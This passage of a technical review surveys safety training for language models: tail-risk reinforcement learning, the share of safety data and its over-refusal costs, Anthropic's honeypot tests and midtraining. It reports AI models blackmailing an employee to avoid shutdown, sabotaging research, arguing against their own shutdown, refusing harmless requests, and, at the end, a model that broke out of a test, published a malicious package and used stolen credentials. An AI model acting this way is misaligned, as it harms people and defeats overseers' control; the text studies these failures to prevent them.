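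DAT would be a better test. It already uses CAT for its inner step, so WARDEN's log-sum-exp loss could replace the average without changing the generated prompts. DAT selects the prompts once, based on how well they work on the model before training. WARDEN could then shift weight toward the prompts that remain hard as the model learns.

Giving extra weight to high-loss prompts has two likely difficulties. A generated prompt may have a high loss because it is harmless or doesn't match its harmful answer, and extra weight on such prompts could increase over-refusal. DAT's batches also hold only eight examples, about half of them harmful, so weights calculated within a batch would compare only around four prompts at a time.

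Group DRO could get around the second difficulty. DAT generates each prompt to elicit a known harmful behavior, so every prompt already has a group label, and a developer could keep a running weight for each of the 100 behaviors across batches. This would focus training on the behaviors the model handles worst, while the diffusion model kept supplying new ways of asking for them. A useful experiment would train the same model with and without generated prompts, and with and without weights, then test all four versions on a kind of attack none of them had seen.

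## Training on the worst outputs with tail-risk reinforcement learning

WARDEN's weights and DAT's generated prompts both change which prompts a model trains on. But a safety-trained model can also give a harmful answer to a plain request once in thousands of random samples, and changing the prompts doesn't directly address that. Reinforcement learning looks better suited to such failures because it trains on the model's own sampled answers. The tail-risk version is meant to improve the worst of these answers instead of the average one, usually by maximizing conditional value at risk (CVaR).

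### How CVaR counts a rare failure

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and has a loss of 100, while all the others have a loss of 0. The mean loss is 0.1. The worst 1% of answers contains nine harmless answers for every harmful one, so its average loss is 10. The worst 0.1% contains only harmful answers, so its average loss is 100. Halving the number of harmful answers lowers the mean by 0.05, the same as making every answer more useful by 0.05, but it lowers the average over the worst 0.1% by 50.

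With rewards instead of costs, let $R$ be the reward of a random answer and $q_\alpha$ the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of answers fall below. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q_\alpha] = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 0 or −100. With $\alpha = 0.01$, setting $\eta = 0$ gives $0 - 100 \times 0.1 = -10$. This is the maximum, as it should be. Other values of $\eta$ give lower results, such as −55 for $\eta = -50$ and −1,000 for $\eta = 10$. The second formula is convenient because an algorithm can adjust the threshold $\eta$ gradually during training, without sorting all the answers.

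Maximizing CVaR is also a form of distributionally robust optimization without groups. CVaR equals the average reward under the worst reweighting in which no answer counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its normal share. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an answer can count for up to 100 times its normal share.

The result depends on whether the tail covers all prompts together or each prompt separately. One model might always fail on one prompt in 1,000, while another fails once in 1,000 samples on every prompt. Across all prompts together, the worst 0.1% of answers have an average cost of 100 for both models. If training takes the worst 0.1% of answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, the cost is 100 for the second model but only 0.1 for the first. The per-prompt version is therefore right for failures that are rare among samples, but it averages away failures confined to rare prompts.

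### Risk-averse RLHF

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses two early language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In one task, the model had to continue the opening of a film review positively. In two others, it had to continue Wikipedia comments or passages from the web without being toxic.

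The method trains only on the lowest-reward answers in each batch. If it did this from the start, the model would rarely train on a good answer, so Chaudhary and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text. They then trained on full batches for a while before gradually shrinking the selection to the worst fraction $\alpha$.

The table shows GPT-2's average score on the least favorable test prompts. Higher scores are better. For film reviews, these prompts were openings with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower.

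| Task | Original | Fine-tuned on good text | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web passages | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training beat standard RLHF on all three tasks. The margin on film reviews is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 across three training runs. In a single run with GPT-J, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

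When Chaudhary and colleagues concentrated training further on bad answers by reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, the average reward over 5,000 test samples rose from 1.57 to 1.76. However, the model became slightly worse at predicting a fixed sample of positive text. Another drawback is visible only in the outputs. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid and stopped just after "The acting", the risk-averse model continued by calling the acting fantastic, which earned a good score but made no sense in that review.

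The "tail" in this test is a set of difficult prompts, and the score is an average over the model's answers to them. The test is therefore much closer to measuring worst-group accuracy than to testing for rare outputs. With $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, training also concentrated on a large share of all answers rather than on exceptional ones.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF, an earlier method, scores helpfulness and harm separately. It maximizes a reward for helpfulness while keeping the average harm cost below a limit, so very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

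RAD builds on first-order stochastic dominance. Sort a model's answers from cheapest to most costly, and let $Q(u)$ be the cost at position $u$ between 0 and 1. A new model is safer than a reference model in this strong sense if its cost is no higher at any position. This is hard to enforce exactly, so RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_{\text{new}}(u),\, 0\big)\,du \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

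The weights $w(u)$ set how much each position in the distribution counts. Putting all the weight evenly on the worst few percent gives a CVaR version. During training, an answer earns a bonus for every cost level it stays below, and the weights set the size of each bonus.

The condition is weaker than its name suggests, because it counts improvements and ignores deterioration. With equal weights and $\kappa = 10$, a model could lower the cost by 20 on its mildest 60% of answers, raise it by 50 on the worst 1%, and still pass with a total of 12. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the target guarantees a lower tail cost only if such deterioration disappears, which they say typically happens as training converges.

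They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with prompts from BeaverTails, sampling two answers per prompt in training. The first column gives the share of answers that a cost model classified as safe. For the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers to HarmBench prompts were less harmful than the Safe RLHF model's. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: better / tie / worse |
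|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55 | 11.5 / 20.4 / 68.1 |
| Safe RLHF | 93 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| RAD, weights rising as a power | 96 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gain seems to come from emphasizing the tail rather than from the dominance condition itself. CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. As expected, they gave a lower cost in the tail but a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. The answers also received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model.

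The cost model used to count safe answers also supplied the training signal, so those percentages may be too high. On HarmBench, scored by a separate judge, the CVaR version's advantage was 3.7 points, less than the variation between runs. The versions with gradually rising weights did somewhat better there. They may be more robust because they don't depend entirely on the few answers with the highest estimated costs.

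### One model for several levels of risk

A developer might want a small $\alpha$ for a medical service and a large one for a creative-writing tool. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so a developer can change the level of caution without retraining. Their objective takes the CVaR of the answers to each prompt, then averages it over prompts and values of $\alpha$. This is the per-prompt version, which suits rare samples.

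A small second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and each $\alpha$. Training moves the threshold toward the point where a fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled answers fall below it. The language model then learns from how far its answers fall short of the threshold. In the preferred design, $\alpha$ changes some of the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to its size and 8% to training time.

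The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. Training used five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and testing used values between them. Liu, Wu and colleagues compared the adjustable model with separate models, each trained for one level using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
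|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fixed, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The two fixed models give the clearest evidence that emphasizing the tail can improve it. They used the same algorithm, but training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the safety score of the worst fifth of answers from 5.57 to 8.48. Scores varied by only about 0.2 between runs. The pattern was similar on film reviews, where the broader average fell. Those scores varied by about 0.25, however, so the differences are much less certain.

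Setting $\alpha$ in the prompt of an untrained model worked badly, with a safety score of 0.98 for the worst fifth. Liu, Wu and colleagues also had Google's language model Gemma 4 judge the answers. Models trained specifically for each level won 52% to 56% of the safety comparisons with the adjustable one, so making the model adjustable slightly lowers quality.

The smallest tail used in this training is still the worst 10% of answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$ and note that the same control could make a model less careful. For failures that occur once in 10,000 answers, a suitable $\alpha$ would be about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest they used, and two problems become severe at that level.

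### Too few bad samples

Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. The largest experiment by Zhao and colleagues, discussed below, sampled four answers to each of 20,000 prompts per pass through the data. If one in a million answers is harmful, those 80,000 samples would include 0.08 harmful answers on average, and collecting ten would take about 125 passes.

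CVaR doesn't change this, because it can only give more weight to answers the model has sampled. The worst 1% of 80,000 samples is 800 answers. If none of them is harmful, training works on the 800 worst ordinary answers, which may just be clumsy or off topic. A smaller $\alpha$ wastes more samples. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the method of Chaudhary and colleagues would generate 10,000 answers for each one it used.

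Even with unlimited samples, progress can slow as a bad output becomes rarer. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each possible output, and $p$ is the probability of the only bad one. On average, the reinforcement learning update lowers $\ln p$ at a rate proportional to $p$, because $p$ determines how often the bad output appears. Halving $p$ from one in a million then takes about 1,000 times as long as halving it from one in 1,000. Real models can do better by generalizing from similar outputs, but the objective doesn't ensure this.

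### Magnified label errors

The weight of up to $1/\alpha$ also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. If all flagged answers get the same low reward, only about 9% of the answers in the worst 1% would be harmful. Most of the training effort would go into suppressing harmless answers, which would likely cause over-refusal.

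Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyze this problem for human comparisons. In each of $K$ rounds, a person compares the learner's latest attempt with a fixed reference attempt, and an adversary can reverse up to $C$ of the answers. For their algorithm, they prove an upper limit on the total loss in CVaR relative to the best possible behavior. When the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the limit grows roughly like

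$$\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{s\,\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $s$ measures how strongly people's answers depend on reward differences. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first term, the ordinary cost of learning, by 10. It multiplies the second, the cost of wrong labels, by 100. These are upper limits, so the actual damage may be smaller.

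Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, since a wrong label does most damage there. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight. The algorithm reduced losses under four kinds of attack in small simulations, none of which involved a language model. But unusual failures are likely to have poorly understood features, so the algorithm may give less weight to the examples that matter most in tail-risk training. Checking the highest-cost answers by hand would be a less risky way to use a small $\alpha$, as long as there are few enough to check.

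### Learning to propose bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues tackle the lack of samples by training a second language model to produce bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, trains the main model $p$ in the direction

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big]}_{\text{standard reinforcement learning}} \;-\; \gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla \log p(y)\big]}_{\text{suppression of bad outputs}}.$$

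The first part makes an answer $y$ more likely if its reward $r(y)$ is above a baseline $b$, the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The second part makes answers from the distribution $\sigma$ less likely, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. The distribution $\sigma$ favors low rewards but also takes account of how likely the main model is to give the answer:

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}.$$

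Nobody can sample from $\sigma$ directly, so the second model $q$ learns to approximate it. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. Draw several answers from $q$ and score them with the reward model.
2. Give each answer the weight $p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}/q(y)$, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Use the weighted answers to move $q$ closer to $\sigma$.
4. Draw other answers from $p$ for the standard part of the update.
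5. Update $p$ with both parts.

Suppose the main model would give a harmful answer once in a million samples, while $q$ gives it once in ten. The harmful answer has a reward of −5. An ordinary answer has a reward of 3 and a probability of 0.1 under both models. With $\beta = 2$, the harmful answer gets a weight of $10^{-5} \times e^{10} \approx 0.22$ and the ordinary one gets $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$. After rescaling, the harmful answer has almost 99% of the weight, although the main model would practically never have produced it in training.

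Suppression then no longer slows down as the bad output becomes rare. In the simple model with one score per output, $\ln p$ falls at a roughly constant rate, so each halving of $p$ takes about as long as the one before. This holds only while $q$ keeps producing the bad output.

The training objective for the proposal model $q$ penalizes it for leaving out parts of $\sigma$, because if it found only one kind of bad output, training would not suppress the others. Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on samples from $\sigma$, with the samples' average reward as the baseline. This taught the main model to produce bad outputs, because nearly all the samples were bad and the update made the least bad of them more likely.

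### An experiment with exact probabilities

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues made the task so small that they could calculate the failure rate without sampling. DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, had to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A continuation counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. If $B$ is that list, $a$ the first token and $b$ the second, the total probability of a bad output is

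$$\sum_{a \in B} p(a) + \sum_{a \notin B} p(a) \sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid a).$$

The model has about 50,000 possible first tokens, so a computer can evaluate the sum completely.

The standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods. The sampling argument predicts this pattern, which doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of a small probability.

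The good average reward is less impressive given that typical outputs by the end of training were "member member" and "contributor contributor". Nothing in the objective kept the language natural, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model. The outputs became varied again, and RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of bad outputs at a similar overall score.

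### Tests on two chat models

The next experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers of up to 100 tokens. The 20,000 training prompts mixed harmful and ordinary requests. Rewards for the smaller model ranged from about −7 to 7, and an answer counted as bad if its reward was below −5. Rewards for the larger model ranged from about −10 to 10, and the cutoff was −7.

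Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with REINFORCE, PPO, and two other baselines. One was REINFORCE with an added penalty that rises exponentially as the reward falls. The other used RePULSe's two-part update but took its low-reward answers from the main model instead of a second one. Each method could draw the same number of samples, but RePULSe uses half of its samples on the second model, so its main model received only half as many updates.

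The comparison is based on the trade-off between the share of bad answers on new prompts and the average reward after a penalty for drifting from the original model. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off than the baselines with the 1-billion-parameter model, but with the smaller model it did so only at low rates of bad answers, the range more relevant to safety. Giving all methods the same number of updates increased RePULSe's advantage.

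The fourth baseline is the most informative about transfer. Zhao and colleagues show that its suppression term has the same effect, on average, as changing the reward so that low-reward answers count for more. The baseline therefore in effect reweights the model's own samples, much as CVaR does. RePULSe beat it using the same kind of update and the same target $\sigma$, so the advantage most likely comes from the examples the second model supplied.

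The results were similar when measured by CVaR over the worst 0.01% of answers for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. These tails are far thinner than those in the earlier experiments, but they contain few answers. The test drew 50,000 answers for each training run of the smaller model, so the worst 0.01% is five answers. For the larger model, the worst 0.3% of 10,000 answers is 30. Averaging over ten training runs of the smaller model and five of the larger one makes the comparison less noisy, but tests of this size can't show how the models behave in the worst one in a million answers.

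Zhao and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, using ten harmful prompts that were not in the training data. For each prompt, they used GCG to find a ten-token suffix and then sampled 1,000 answers. The attack succeeded if at least one answer fell below the threshold. This test is strict because a model with a 0.1% chance of giving a bad answer would fail it 63% of the time. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, even though its training included no GCG attacks. But ten prompts is a small sample, and one of them asked for insults for a vegetarian, so the result is weak evidence of better protection against serious attacks.

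### Small models and a stand-in for harm

Both chat models are much smaller than current systems, and 100 tokens is too short for many dangerous answers, such as detailed instructions or a long series of actions by an agent. The reward threshold is only a rough stand-in for harm. Zhao and colleagues set it low enough that most answers below it were clearly bad, knowing they would miss other bad answers. The second model learned to produce whatever the reward model scored low. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, it produced a list of metals and remarks about bacteria, an answer that is reasonable to suppress but has little to do with danger.

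RePULSe's advantage also depended on having enough training. The experiments used fairly strong penalties for drifting from the original model, so training had nearly converged by the end and the baselines gained little from their extra updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe trained for two passes through the data could beat baselines trained for two, but it was far behind those trained for four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe would eventually outperform the baselines, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

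The greatest concern with an already safe model is that the second model may have nothing to learn from at first. The second model can begin as a copy of the main model, and it learns from the low-reward answers it happens to find. If the main model gives harmful answers once in a million samples, so does the copy. The exponential form of $\sigma$ helps somewhat, because it always pushes $q$ toward lower rewards, even when no answer is below the threshold. In limited tests, a version that simply targeted all answers below the threshold did worse. But following gradually falling rewards may lead to nonsense instead of a hidden dangerous behavior. Zhao and colleagues expect that starting from a better-trained model would make the problem harder.

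### Emphasis needs a supply of examples

On the image benchmarks, worst-case weights help only while the model still makes errors in training, and the same is true in reinforcement learning. But while a classifier sees its rare group on every pass through the data, a language model has to generate its own bad examples, and these can disappear from training even though the failure still occurs in deployment. Emphasizing the worst outputs therefore helps only if training continues to include examples of them.

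The successful CVaR experiments fit this well. Before RAD's training, 45% of Qwen's answers were unsafe, so ordinary sampling produced many of them, and giving them more weight in training made them less common. None of the three CVaR methods comes with evidence that it works when bad answers are too rare to sample. RePULSe has some evidence of this, from an experiment with two-token answers and from tests on small chat models.

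RePULSe supplies bad answers to given prompts but doesn't look for new prompts. Zhao and colleagues see it as a complement to adversarial training, and DAT would be an obvious source of new prompts. The second model could also start from something less safe than a copy of the main model. Angell and colleagues measure rare outputs by changing a model's activations to make unsafe versions of it, and a developer could use such a version to propose rare outputs for training. The unsafe version would have to stay fairly close to the main model. Otherwise, the main model would almost never give many of the proposed answers, and after the weighting in step 2, a single answer might determine the whole update.

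## Training on red-team scenarios in Anthropic's honeypot experiments

If developers can describe a rare failure, they can train against it without waiting for it to turn up in the model's own samples. They can write or generate thousands of situations that invite the failure, pair them with good responses and train on the result. But they have to decide how much of this data to add, and good behavior in invented situations may not carry over to situations nobody thought of.

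### The right share of safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned small models on them. Without safety examples, 44 of 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, less than 5% of the data, made answers much less harmful with no measurable loss of ability. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

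Bianchi and colleagues, who did not test jailbreaks, found that even the phrasing of plain requests affected whether models complied. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

Later studies found the same trade-off but no share of safety data that works in every case. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that each additional batch of safety examples improved safety less, while over-refusal kept rising. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. Using more general data preserved the models' abilities better but weakened the safety gains.

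The balance can also shift by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 without changing the amount of general data. The general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share reversed most of the increase, although the test had only 34 harmless requests. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers also added more examples of helpful answers in such cases. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at over-refusal gave the best balance.

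The content of the examples can matter as much as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on safety answers that only explain what is wrong with a request, only refuse it, or do both. Models trained on explanations alone refused the fewest harmless requests for every number of examples tested, from 256 to 2,048.

Badly chosen safety data can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 20.2% of the time without safety data, 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails, and 7.5% with random examples from another dataset, Aegis. BeaverTails contains unsafe answers, which probably explain much of the increase.

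DataRx uses the model's activations to select requests where the dataset's answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own. It lowered the success rate to 13.7% with BeaverTails and 4.3% with Aegis. Part of the gain comes from selecting only refusals of harmful requests, since two other methods with that restriction reached 27.9% and 31.1% on BeaverTails. The remaining improvement suggests that safety examples help most where the model still gets the answer wrong.

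### What the honeypot tests measure

These studies all concern requests that a model should refuse. A honeypot test instead places the model in a fictional situation where it has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Unethical choices were therefore common in these situations, even if such situations are rare in normal use.

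Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehavior mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced the misbehavior, which makes it less likely that such training had caused it.

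### From 22% to 1%

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misaligned behavior by training on scenarios much like the honeypot tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. The rate of misaligned actions on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed how they generated the responses, giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the unethical option. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and almost tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

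The most efficient dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call the difficult-advice data, contained no honeypots. In it, a user asks the model for advice about a dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The model explains the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

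| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, answers that avoid the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers that discuss the ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Giving the right cases too little weight can't easily explain the disappointing result in the second row, since all 10,000 transcripts were close to the test. Giving them more weight might have helped as little as repeating the contractors' examples did for Redwood's injury filter.

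### What held-out audits showed

Training on the advice data and training on the larger honeypot set gave equally good results on the honeypot tests. But on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehavior, training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on the advice data had the best overall result on that assessment.

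Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, and it almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on honeypots. This comparison is weaker evidence than the audits of the experimental models because the released models also differ in many other ways.

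Training on situations close to a test also makes the test less useful. A low honeypot score before the training would have been some evidence of good behavior in other unfamiliar situations, but afterwards it may only mean that the model has learned how to behave in honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. They object to using it for blackmail because they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. The distinction is reasonable, but developers may not know in advance which kind of fault they have. A jailbreak that looks isolated may be one of many ways to exploit the same weakness, as R2D2's remaining failures on reworded requests suggest.

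### Amount, quality and distance from the test

The amount of data explains the least of the improvement. Tripling the honeypot data lowered the rate from 3% to 1%, a useful improvement but much smaller than the drop from 15% to 3% between datasets of about the same size. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

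Small datasets can produce large gains on other tests too. In an experiment on automated alignment research, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. The best solution used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Anthropic cautions that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

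The evidence that response quality matters is much stronger. To produce the advice data, Claude first drafted and revised the user's question. It then answered under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Claude skipped revising the questions, the rate of misaligned actions was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When it skipped rewriting the answers, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

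It is less clear which aspect of quality matters. The rewritten answers may contain better reasoning or simply stay closer to the constitution. The unrewritten answers also came from a model instructed to behave well, and a similar step had been enough to get the honeypot data to 3%. Perhaps examples that look unlike the test help only when they make the underlying principle very clear.

In a simpler setting, de la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of including reasons in training answers. They trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers after training on examples alone and 94.5% when each training answer also stated the rule. But it boxed 62.5% when the training answers instead included a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes, and the researchers cannot explain why. Some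 of the benefit that Kutasov and colleagues attribute to ethical reasoning could therefore come from other changes to the answers. In another of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, more explicit reasons made a model argue more strongly against its own shutdown, so the technique can strengthen bad behavior as well as good.

How closely the training data resemble the test could plausibly explain the audit results, but no experiment isolates this factor. The advice data differ from the honeypots in form, because the user has the dilemma and the model only has to answer, but they are closer in subject. Kutasov and colleagues began the process by describing the behavior that worried them, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asking Claude for relevant principles. A cleaner experiment would keep the principles and the quality of the answers fixed and vary only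 how much the situations resemble the test.

In a smaller experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the form of their reinforcement learning tasks. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were not useful for the requests, but honeypot results improved somewhat faster during training. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from superficial differences, such as the absence of tools.

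### Midtraining on documents

Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on text and later fine-tuning. Developers can use this stage to train the model on documents about good behavior instead of examples of it. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, without targeting the honeypots. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

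*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows why the documents might help. The researchers trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The statements alone did not establish the reason for the preferences, and the same ambiguity may be why 10,000 correct honeypot transcripts taught Claude so little.

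The researchers then wrote guidance on how a model should think about its own replacement and trained two Qwen models on documents about that guidance, a step called midtraining. Next, they fine-tuned the models on simple conversations without tools. The test scenarios resembled the blackmail test and gave the model a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The table shows the percentage of misaligned actions. The middle column shows results for models that skipped midtraining and were fine-tuned on conversations with written-out reasoning.

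| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed to match fine-tuning alone by a factor of 10 to 60. With up to 80,000 examples, though, fine-tuning with reasoning matched the midtrained version on Qwen3-32B. Both versions were close to zero by then, so the test could no longer show which was better.

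Midtraining seems to limit the damage that de la Fuente and Conmy found after further fine-tuning on ordinary data. At their worst points, the Qwen3-32B model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, and the one with midtraining had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

A different kind of document worked less well in a larger test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, found that training on more text about well-behaved AIs improved alignment, and that adding this text only in the last 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, another on 230,000 about AIs making bad ones, and a third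 skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training.

On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. The differences shrank as the tests became less similar to the documents. In most chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made the model more aware of alignment as a topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

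These results don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to matching the two combined. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its documents also described fictional choices rather than a specification for the model to follow.

OpenAI's good documents led to clearly better results than its bad ones on the blackmail test, but only one other chat test showed a clear difference between them. Much of the favorable evidence from Kutasov and colleagues and from Li and colleagues comes from the same family of scenarios. Behavior in those scenarios may be unusually easy to improve, so midtraining needs testing on a wider range of failures.

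Training on behavior may generalize more widely than training on documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that performance improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

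### Gaps behind the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Gaps in training coverage also matter outside designed experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real.

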